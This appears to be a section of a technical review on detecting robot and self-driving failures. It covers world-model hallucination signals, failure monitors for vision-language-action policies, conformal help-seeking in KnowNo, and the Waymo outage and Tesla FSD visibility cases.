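A second encoder can't help if the cameras never recorded the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the safety filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, but it never failed when a thermal camera was added.

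In a second task, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Using the camera alone, the software estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once in the 50 trials. Kim and colleagues also improved the filters for robots with only an ordinary camera, partly by using the extra sensor during training, but those robots became more cautious.

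A gap between prediction and observation can also come from a faulty camera. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* uses these gaps to protect a driving policy from sensor noise, and reports that the policy kept performing well in two simulators. Guarding against bad sensor data is the right response to a dirty lens, but the error on the slippery patch was in the prediction, not the images.

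### Can these errors be predicted and prevented?

Researchers call a plausible but false prediction from a world model a hallucination. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that the cause is mostly a lack of training data for particular situations, and that more suitable data can fix it. They trained a model with 350 million adjustable numbers on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of error:

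- The encoder replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. For example, it puts the robot and the goal in the right places but surrounds them with the walls of a different maze.
- The prediction ignores the robot's action.
- The sequence becomes physically impossible, as when a ball in a video game jumps back into play after a goal.

Hansen and Wang compute three signals to detect these errors in advance. The first turns a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the state has changed. The other two rely on how this model makes predictions, which is by gradually removing random noise. The second measures how much the prediction is still shifting near the end of that process, and the third repeats the process from different noise and measures how much the results differ. On 9,000 sequences that the model hadn't trained on, each signal had a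 correlation of about 0.8 with the size of the error.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Berger and colleagues' finding, although the third signal closely resembles ensemble disagreement, because the two papers tested different things. Hansen and Wang show that the signals are higher for sequences that turn out badly than for those that turn out well. Berger and colleagues followed single sequences and found that disagreement doesn't grow along with the error. A signal can rank tasks by difficulty well and still fail to show that a particular prediction has gone wrong by its fortieth step. The papers also studied different generations of Dreamer.

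To test prevention, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new recordings for each of ten tasks that the model had never encountered, and trained it further. They then measured how well a planner performed with the model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| New training data | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Random movements | 0.23 |
| Movements chosen because the first signal was high | 0.33 |
| A person or an expert program playing | 0.36 |
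| All sources combined | 0.39 |

Data chosen with the signal were nearly as useful as expert data, while data from random movements made the planner worse than adding no data. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The overall result is encouraging because 50 recordings is a practical number for many robots. Hansen and Wang worked entirely in simulation, and they note that real sensors or much larger models might behave differently.

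*MEND* (2026) tries to repair predictions without retraining. It divides a predicted latent state into patches, finds the suspicious ones and moves them toward values that are normal for the model. It can also save the flagged predictions for later training, which is probably the safer use in a robot. A normal-looking state isn't necessarily the true one, so moving a prediction toward familiar values could produce the same false reassurance as the drift in *Biased Dreams*.

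The car in the slippery area is a hard case for the claim that these errors are predictable. Its training drives could have covered every position and steering command it met there. A measure of missing data would then have rated them as familiar and missed the error, because only the car's response had changed. Some new drives through the area would probably have corrected the world model, but someone would first have had to know the area was there, and the earliest sign of it was the observed error.

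## Detecting failure in robot policies that turn images into movements

Cao and Bansal's filter could catch a wrong prediction because its world model predicted what the cameras would show next. Many newer robots instead run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs the arm's movements directly. A monitor for such a robot has no predicted image to compare with the real one, so it has to estimate whether the current attempt will fail.

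Using OpenVLA's confidence in its own movements to detect failure works no better than guessing. Many researchers use this open-source VLA for such tests.

### What the action probabilities measure

OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into bins and computes a probability for every bin. The arm makes the movement given by the most probable bin for each number, and the process repeats with a new image.

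The model learned these probabilities from demonstrations, which are recordings of robots doing tasks successfully. Training rewards it for assigning a high probability to the bin in the recording. A probability of 90% therefore means, at best, that demonstrators would choose this bin nine times out of ten in such a situation. Even a perfectly calibrated probability can be only weakly related to whether the robot will finish the task.

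Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give an example. While an empty gripper moves through the air, it makes no difference whether it is open or closed. If the demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a well-trained policy (the network that chooses the movements) gives each option 50%. Suppose the other six numbers each have a probability of 95%. The average confidence is then

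(6 × 0.95 + 0.5) / 7 = 89%

although nothing is wrong. Now suppose the gripper closes beside the cup instead of around it. If the next image resembles the start of a normal lift, all seven probabilities can be 95%, and the robot carries nothing to the plate with higher confidence than before.

Some VLAs have no such probabilities. The models π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, start with random numbers and gradually refine them into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this process doesn't naturally provide a probability for the movements it produces.

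### A score no better than guessing

Researchers usually grade failure detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose two failures have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

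In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested OpenVLA on 100 attempts at LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and it succeeded in 58. Godwin used the probability of the least certain of the seven numbers as the model's confidence, which gave an AUROC of 0.4485. This result fits guessing and doesn't establish that the robot was more confident when it was failing, because with 42 failures and 58 successes, chance alone easily moves the AUROC 0.06 away from 0.5. The same measure scored about 0.56 on 50 other attempts, which also fits guessing.

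*SAFE* (2025) reports similar results for OpenVLA. Four measures based on the model's action probabilities had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54. The measures did somewhat better on π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that, unlike π0, outputs probabilities. One of them reached 0.69 on new tasks.

### SAFE, which uses the policy's internal features

SAFE is also the name of the detector that the paper presents. In its simpler version, it does the following at every step:

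1. Copy the policy's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer just before it turns them into a movement.
2. Feed them to a small two-layer network that outputs a number between 0 and 1.
3. Add this number to the total for the attempt so far. The total is the failure score.
4. Raise an alarm if the score is above the threshold for that moment.

The small network is trained on successful and failed attempts, labeled only by how each one ended. Training pushes its output toward 1 at every step of a failed attempt and toward 0 at every step of a successful one. An attempt that is going well might add 0.1 to the score per step and reach 2 after 20 steps. If the robot then drops something and the output rises to 0.6, the score reaches 8 after another ten steps. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond per step.

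The design relies on the policy's internal features being similar when it fails at different tasks. When the researchers plotted π0-FAST's features in two dimensions, failed attempts at different simulated tasks ended up in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one attempt, the features moved into this zone when the robot dropped a pot.

The table gives AUROCs for this version of SAFE on training tasks and new tasks. The two real-robot rows come from a later test by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues on the same recordings.

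| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four simulated tests | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| OpenVLA in simulation | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, eight pick-and-place tasks | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Real arm, 13 varied tasks | 0.79 | 0.64 |

In the last test, more than a third of the pairs from new tasks are in the wrong order, and the plotted features show no failure zone. The paper suggests that these failures have less in common because the tasks are more varied. The tasks include closing a door, unfolding a cloth and pressing a button. The good result on eight similar tasks fits this explanation.

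Differences in how long attempts last can also inflate AUROCs from simulation. The LIBERO simulator ends a successful attempt when the task is done but lets a failed one run until time is up, so failures last longer. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) got a perfect AUROC of 1 just by counting steps. A monitor that measured how long the arm had barely moved scored 0.979 over whole attempts but 0.637 over their early part. SAFE avoids this flaw in its LIBERO figures by comparing all attempts at a task at the same moment.

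### What the alarm threshold guarantees

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, using only successful attempts. The threshold changes over the course of an attempt, which suits a score that accumulates. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a simpler form of the same method. They record the highest risk score in each of 50 successful attempts. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the second highest of these 50 scores. The score of a new successful attempt then has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold throughout.

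The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, because the calculation used no failed attempts. A detector that assigned risk scores at random would also satisfy it but would miss about 95% of failures.

It also doesn't give the chance that an alarm is real. *SAFE* describes an alarm as a failure declared "with nominal confidence" 1 − α, which would be 95% here, but that confuses the chance that an alarm is real with the chance that a successful attempt raises no alarm. Suppose a detector catches 60% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes. If one attempt in ten fails, 57% of its alarms are real, but that drops to 20% if only one in 50 fails.

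Even the limit on false alarms assumes that new attempts resemble the calibration attempts, and a new task breaks that assumption. In three of SAFE's five tests on new tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned a detector of the same type to a 5% false-alarm rate, but it raised false alarms on 26.5% of successful attempts at tasks it hadn't trained on.

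Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe a method that looks for a threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen rate and catches at least a certain share of failures before they happen. Calibrating it requires failed attempts as well as successful ones. If no threshold meets both targets, the method returns none, so an engineer learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough. The method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the targets.

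When the method returned a threshold, both limits held in every run on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs, while the limit from the ordinary conformal method held in at most 21% of all runs. This comparison somewhat favors the new method because it excludes the runs where the new method found no threshold. The limits were also loose, allowing false alarms on 10% to 50% of successful attempts.

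### Detectors that don't train on failures

Failed attempts are expensive to collect on a real robot and can damage it, so several monitors learn only from successful attempts or need no training.

Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks whether a policy's successive plans agree. Suppose a policy plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans another ten. The last five movements of the old plan and the first five of the new one cover the same moments. If the old plan moves the arm left and the new one moves it right, the policy may be failing. But there may also be two good ways to do the task, so Sentinel draws many possible plans each time (256 in the original work) and compares the two sets. A robot can also fail while its plans agree, by consistently repeating a useless movement, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge from the images whether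 the task is progressing.

How well the consistency check works depends on how the policy fails. SAFE's simulated tests used ten plans at a time. On new tasks with π0-FAST, whose failures mostly involved unstable movements, the check scored 0.85, better than every other method. It scored 0.48 with π0.

FAIL-Detect, a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues, learns what successful attempts look like and raises an alarm when the robot's inputs look different. It can therefore raise false alarms on new tasks, where the inputs look different from the start even if the attempt is going well.

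*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of successful attempts to fit a linear formula that estimates how much of the task remains from π0.5's internal features. No one has to label progress by hand, because the halfway point of a recording counts as half the task remaining. During a new attempt, the monitor compares the formula's estimate with how much should remain given the time elapsed. If successful attempts take 100 steps on average, 40% should remain at step 60. If the estimate is 70%, the robot is behind by 30 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when this lag exceeds a threshold.

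They compared it with the other approaches on the same attempts:

| Monitor | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency check | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| FAIL-Detect on internal features | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| SAFE (trained on failures too) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Progress probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

FAIL-Detect detects unfamiliar inputs, so one would expect its drop between the first two columns. The real-arm column, which comes from 120 attempts at six tasks, instead measures whether moments after a failure score higher than all other moments. A score based only on elapsed time would also do fairly well on this, because the moments after a failure come late in an attempt. The progress probe's score includes elapsed time, and Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't include a time-only score in the comparison, so part of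 the probe's lead may come from elapsed time.

Lee and Har's method makes four copies of the policy, adds small random changes to each copy's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and measures how much the movements from the copies and the original differ. This works like an ensemble of separately trained large models, but needs no training.

They tested it with π0.5 on 6,000 simulated attempts in which objects had moved, the background had changed or objects had a different color or size. Its average AUROC was 0.866. Drawing five plans from the unchanged policy and comparing them gave 0.814. Two detectors of unfamiliar inputs did worse on average and were inconsistent, with one ranging from 0.54 to 0.97 depending on the test. That same detector did best on a real arm that had learned to pick up a green cup and now faced a black one, scoring 0.948 compared with 0.862 for the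 weight changes. This may well be because, in a single task with one kind of change, the attempts with unfamiliar inputs are also the ones that fail.

The method's performance depends heavily on the size of the random changes. On the real arm, the best size scored 0.75 in a tuning test, and one three times larger scored 0.40. Lee and Har chose the size using 20 successful and 10 failed attempts, so the method still needs a few failures for tuning.

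*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that require little computation, because each catches different failures. One detects failures early but less accurately, and does well when a robot keeps retrying the same action. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

### Training the policy to be less confident when it fails

Godwin tried to repair the policy's own confidence instead of adding a detector. The training uses pairs of moments from the same task, taken about the same fraction of the way through a successful attempt and a failed one. It adjusts the policy until its average confidence is at least 0.2 higher in the successful attempt. If the confidence is 0.80 in the successful attempt and 0.75 in the failed one, the difference is 0.15 too small, and the training penalty is the square of that shortfall, 0.0225.

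The AUROC rose to an average of 0.739 over three training runs. With the same least-certain-number measure as before, it rose from 0.4485 to 0.733, so the gain doesn't come from a change of measure. But the adjusted policies succeeded in 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 test attempts, an average of 55%, compared with 58% for the original.

A drop of three attempts in 100 could be chance, but the training could also plausibly have caused it. A failed attempt can contain good movements, and the training lowers the policy's confidence in those too. This can change which bin is the most probable, and so what the robot does. Godwin didn't test this explanation.

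A simpler alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and fit a linear formula to its internal features. Godwin did this, and the formula scored 0.644. The adjusted policies scored 0.096 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so they may have no real advantage. The linear formula has 4,097 adjustable numbers, doesn't reduce the robot's performance, and can be replaced without retesting the policy. It seems the better choice for most robots.

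### Warnings that come before the failure

AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm comes in time. Bhardwaj and colleagues set their monitors to allow 5% false alarms and measured the share of simulated failures each had caught by different points in the attempt. The progress probe caught none in the first quarter, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. A version of SAFE with a memory of earlier steps caught 11%, 37% and 72% at the same points.

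The most recent comparison on common tests, by Podolinsky and colleagues, counts only alarms raised before or at the moment of failure. They used Google's Gemini model to label that moment from video, defining it as the earliest point when the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. Their proposed detector is similar to SAFE but trains only on the part of a failed attempt before the failure. They reason that images of a spilled cup teach a detector to recognize spills that have already happened.

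Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all thresholds that allow false alarms on up to 40% of successful attempts. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of attempts would score 20.

| Detector | Simulation, new tasks | Simulation, new skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolinsky and colleagues | 40 | 39 | 48 | 26 |
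| SAFE with memory | 40 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| SAFE without memory | 42 | 24 | 40 | 20 |
| Distance from past successes and failures | 31 | 16 | 43 | 20 |
| Sentinel's consistency check | 28 | 22 | – | – |

Training a detector on the part before the failure helps most when the robot attempts a kind of action missing from the training data, such as pushing a button. But when a real robot attempts a new task, which is when a warning would matter most, even the best detector scores only 6 points above random alarms. That figure is rough because the test covered eight tasks.

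### How much the internal features add

*SAFE* concludes that VLAs contain "sufficient high-level knowledge about task success and failure". If so, the policy's internal features contain information that is missing from its outputs. Godwin's results are consistent with this, since the unmodified model scored 0.45 by its own confidence and 0.64 by the linear formula.

That comparison is uneven, because the linear formula was trained on labeled failures and the raw confidence wasn't. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues removed this difference by training a small network to predict success from the sequence of OpenVLA's action probabilities. Their training method pulls each step's prediction toward the next step's, and the last prediction toward the actual outcome. If the predicted chance of success is 80% at one step and 50% at the next, training moves the 80% toward 50%.

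On new simulated tasks, this network scored 0.73, compared with 0.70 for SAFE. OpenVLA's probabilities therefore contain information about failure, but it is in their pattern rather than their level, and extracting it requires labeled outcomes. This approach is also useful for commercial models whose internal features outsiders can't access. On real arms, the internal features worked better, scoring 0.83 against 0.73 on the pick-and-place tasks and 0.68 against 0.57 on the varied ones.

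Much of the information needed to detect failures may be in the images. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted their progress formula to PaliGemma, the image-and-language model on which π0.5 is built, which had no training on robot movements. The formula detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5. A picture of a cup still on the table, an arm's length from the gripper, is good evidence of a failed grasp, and any capable image model will represent it somehow.

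A detector can find a pattern in a vision-language-action (VLA) model's features that indicates failure, even though the model's movements don't depend on that pattern. This is why the robot carries on after a missed grasp. The detector's success therefore doesn't show that the model is aware of its failures.

### What an alarm is worth

An alarm helps only if the robot can do something better than carry on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this in simulation by saving the complete state of each attempt every few steps, so that they could return to any saved moment. From there, they could let the policy continue with slight random variations in its movements, or they could use a fixed recovery routine in which the robot held still, lowered and opened the gripper if necessary, backed away, and let the policy try again.

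OpenVLA-OFT, a newer version of OpenVLA, failed in 66 of 481 attempts. A moment counted as recoverable if at least one option had about an even chance of success or better.

- In 14 of the 66 failures, there was a moment when simply continuing would have been enough.
- In 34, there was a moment when continuing or the recovery routine would have been enough.
- In the other 32, neither option was good enough at any saved moment.

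For the 34 recoverable failures, the last such moment typically came at step 64 of 220. The monitor that measured how long the arm had barely moved raised alarms at step 133 on average. The recovery routine also did harm in some conditions. With a policy the researchers had deliberately made worse, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

They then calculated whether it pays to stop and start over after an alarm. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. At that rate, a failed attempt that runs to the time limit costs about 0.23 in robot time. Suppose a perfect detector stops every failure at the first step. With 13.7% of attempts failing, it saves

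0.137 × 0.23 = 0.031 per attempt.

A false alarm costs a reset plus the expected cost of finishing the task afterward, about 1.3 in all, and can occur in the 86.3% of attempts that would have succeeded. The savings are gone once the false-alarm rate reaches

0.031 / (0.863 × 1.3) = 2.8%.

The limit on the false alarm rate is between 2.8% and 3.3%, depending on when the false alarms occur. For π0.5 it is between 2.0% and 2.4%. The limit is lower for real detectors because they catch fewer failures and catch them later. For the arm-movement monitor it was 1.0%, but the monitor's false alarm rate was 7.3%. On the two main tests, none of the real monitors was shown to be better than never intervening, although most had passed the usual tests of accuracy and timing. One SAFE monitor did slightly better than never intervening with a weakened policy that failed in a third of its attempts.

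This result depends on how much damage a failure does. In these simulations, robots failed only by running out of time, and nothing broke. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and a perfect detector prevented it, then by the same calculation false alarms on about 13% of successful attempts would be acceptable. A robot that handles knives or works beside people could do far more damage than that, so a detector with many false alarms could still be worthwhile, though it would mostly waste time on a robot sorting blocks.

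None of these studies counts damage or injuries avoided. Podolinsky and colleagues show a few cases in which an alarm paused the robot and correcting the arm's position led to success, but they don't report how often this works. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used their success predictor to choose between possible movements instead of raising alarms, which increased OpenVLA's success rate by 15%. They first tried each movement in the simulator, which a real robot can't do without a good world model.

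Huang and colleagues did measure what happens after an alarm. Their detector estimates the chance of success from how closely π0.5's internal features match those in successful demonstrations. When confidence fell too low, a stronger policy took over for up to four action chunks and then handed control back. They ran 300 simulated attempts with each way of choosing when to help:

| When the stronger policy helped | Attempts with help | Success rate |
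|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 88.7% |
| In randomly chosen attempts | 9% | 89.7% |
| At a fixed time | 9% | 91.0% |
| When confidence was low | 10% | 94.7% |

Low-confidence alarms thus led to 18 more successes from 30 interventions. However, the researchers set the alarm threshold after scoring complete recordings of the test attempts, which isn't possible on a working robot. More interventions also didn't always raise the success rate, which was lower when the stronger policy stepped in on 30% of attempts (92.0%) than when it stepped in on 10%.

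## Asking a person for help

In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, a robot with low confidence handed control to a stronger policy. Outside a simulator, the helper is usually a person, who might choose between a kitchen robot's options, answer a question from a robotaxi or take the wheel of a car. But the robot's software has to detect that it needs help before it can ask, and people can't correct a decision they don't know is in doubt.

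### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Some robots use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to turn a spoken or written instruction into a plan. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo that decides when such a robot should check with a person. It works like this:

1. The language model receives a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles them.
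2. The model then has to pick the correct option by its letter. The probability it assigns to each letter is that option's score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if none of the remaining options is right.

The threshold comes from split conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit that holds with a chosen frequency. Ren and colleagues labeled the correct option in 400 example scenarios and recorded its score in each. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic formula would set the threshold at the 341st highest of those scores. They used a stricter version, designed to meet the target for 99% of the example sets they could have drawn, which sets the threshold at the 357th highest.

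Suppose that score is 0.20. The robot has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl in front of it, and someone tells it to "place the bowl in the microwave". The instruction is from the paper, but the scores here are invented:

| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.09 | No |
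| Pick up the metal bowl | 0.07 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the first option might have scored 0.93. None of the others could then have reached 0.20, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues record the correct option's lowest score across the steps of each example. A threshold based on these scores covers the whole plan.

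The multiple-choice format matters because a sentence's probability falls as it gets longer. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.8, a five-word plan scores 0.33 and an equally good ten-word plan scores 0.11. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of answer letters, the robot asked for help more often in all three simulated settings. With vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", it asked every time, compared with 79% of the time with letters.

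### What the questions achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, but was told only some of them. In another, a mobile robot followed instructions in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, from the highest score down, until the scores add up to a fixed total. They tuned that total so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

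| Test and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| | Fixed total | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Office kitchen, 85% | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| | Fixed total | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met both targets for choosing the right plan and asked fewer questions than the simpler method. In the kitchen, however, it still asked 67 questions per 100 instructions to prevent about 25 wrong plans, so most of the questions were about instructions the robot would have gotten right anyway. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in daily use might need to ask less often.

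Conformal prediction doesn't require a good language model, because the robot asks for help more often when the model is worse. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that favored options D and E regardless of their content, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help with 86% of instructions.

The kitchen robot planned 87% of its tasks correctly but completed only 76%, because its movements succeeded about 86% of the time. Multiplying the planning and movement success rates gives 75%, close to the observed completion rate. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

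### When only one option remains and it is wrong

In one kitchen scenario, a Sprite and a Coke were on a counter above two closed drawers, and the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer." KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask. The person did mean the top drawer, but the instruction gave no reason to prefer it. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias toward top drawers. If people mean the other drawer half the time, a robot with this bias will choose the wrong drawer half the time without asking.

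The 85% target allows for such errors. Suppose that in 30 of the 400 calibration examples, the model is confidently wrong and gives the correct option a score of 0.01. The threshold is the 357th highest score, so 43 examples can fall below it. All 30 of these errors can be among them, in which case the calibration has no effect on them.

If the target were raised to 95%, at most 19 examples could fall below the threshold, so the threshold would drop to 0.01. All five options in the microwave example would then remain. The robot would catch its confident errors because it would ask for help with almost everything.

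The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the robot is right when it acts without asking. In the kitchen test, it acted alone on 33% of instructions, and 87% of all plans were right. If the 13% that were wrong all came from instructions it didn't ask about, then 39% of its unassisted decisions were wrong. If they all came from cases where it asked but the right option was missing, then none of its unassisted decisions were wrong.

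*DROM* (2026) presents a robot arm with several skills. Its software uses conformal prediction to match each request to a skill, and sends doubtful requests to a language model instead of a person. Of 750 test requests, it sent 520 to the language model and handled the other 230 without it, getting 31 of those (13%) wrong. The test also included requests that needed several skills in sequence, which the software should always have sent to the language model. For 20% of these, it found exactly one matching skill and treated the request as clear.

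### What later versions changed

A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, lists several successors to KnowNo. Some distinguish an ambiguous instruction from a difficult task, and others revise a plan by checking its assumptions.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their robot starts from movements instead of written plans. Its policy proposes several sequences of movements, a world model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes each outcome in words. The vision-language model then scores the descriptions, along with "none of the above", and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones. The result determines what kind of help the robot requests:

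- If one sequence remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to demonstrate the movement, and learns from the demonstration.

This is an improvement because a question such as "left or right?" doesn't help a robot that can't do either. In ambiguous situations, the method did 30% better than earlier methods that chose between movements without calibration. Yuan and colleagues also found that without calibration, the vision-language model sometimes chose a faulty sequence when all of them were faulty.

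However, the robot now depends on a world model, which can make plausible but false predictions. If the model predicts that a block will go into its hole when it would miss, the outcome will be described as a success. The robot may then have one convincing option and no reason to ask for help.

Yuan and colleagues also changed how calibration treats instructions with several acceptable answers. Suppose someone asks for a drink, and either tea, which scores 0.6, or Pepsi, which scores 0.1, would be acceptable. KnowNo records the higher score, because keeping one acceptable option is enough for its purposes. Yuan and colleagues record the lower score, so that the robot keeps all the acceptable options and doesn't guess at a preference the person hasn't stated. This lowers the threshold, so the robot asks more questions.

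Another approach is to improve the scores. Ren and colleagues tried retraining GPT-3 on their scenarios, but it overfitted, learning the examples without getting better at new ones. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also retrains the language model, and keeps KnowNo's kind of guarantee for the whole plan. Better scores can reduce both unnecessary questions and silent errors, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

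### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

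Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how many people were answering or how long the cars waited. Its account does show that the software detected its own uncertainty and asked for help as designed, but the people answering couldn't keep up.

Suppose, for example, that a company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each needs a person's help once every 100 minutes on average. That makes ten requests a minute. If each request takes half a minute to answer, five people are busy on average, and a staff of 20 can answer up to 40 requests a minute. As long as the cars' problems are unrelated, there will rarely be more than 20 requests in a minute, so the staff seems more than large enough.

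In a power cut, the cars' problems share a cause. Suppose each car now needs help six times as often, which makes 60 requests a minute. At first, the staff fall behind by 20 requests a minute. The queue grows until about 333 cars, a third of the fleet, are stopped and waiting. The other 667 then generate 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can handle. By then, each car waits more than eight minutes for help.

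Real streets would make this worse, because a waiting car blocks others. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to do if the remote system handles each car separately.

The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection can't ask for help, however many staff are on duty. Axios raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. A robotaxi therefore needs a minimal risk condition (the stopped state it falls back on) that it can reach without a reply from staff and that doesn't block the street.

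Waymo's main fix is to reduce the number of requests. It says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It will also send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Knowing about a power cut removes most of the doubt about why a light is dark. In the example, halving the requests to 30 a minute would prevent the queue from forming.

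The repair also makes the software more confident, which is a risk when the four-way-stop rule is wrong. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A car that has learned to expect a four-way stop still has to detect the officer, and if it doesn't, it is now less likely to ask a person for help.

Staff could also answer a question for many cars at once. If they confirm that the signals are out across a district, no car there needs to request help with a dark signal. Staff would still have to answer individual questions about officers or blocked lanes, but there would be far fewer of those.

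### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Waymo's cars stopped to wait for an answer. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, hands control to the driver while the car is moving. The driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time. FSD relies only on cameras, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a Tesla Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024).

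On March 18, 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The findings are in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026):

- In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.
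- In further crashes that came to light through Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.
- Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.
- Limitations in Tesla's data and labeling may have led it to report too few crashes.

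The wider investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla asked for more time on some answers, and NHTSA agreed on August 6 (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). These findings come from an open investigation, and NHTSA had not yet determined that the software was defective.

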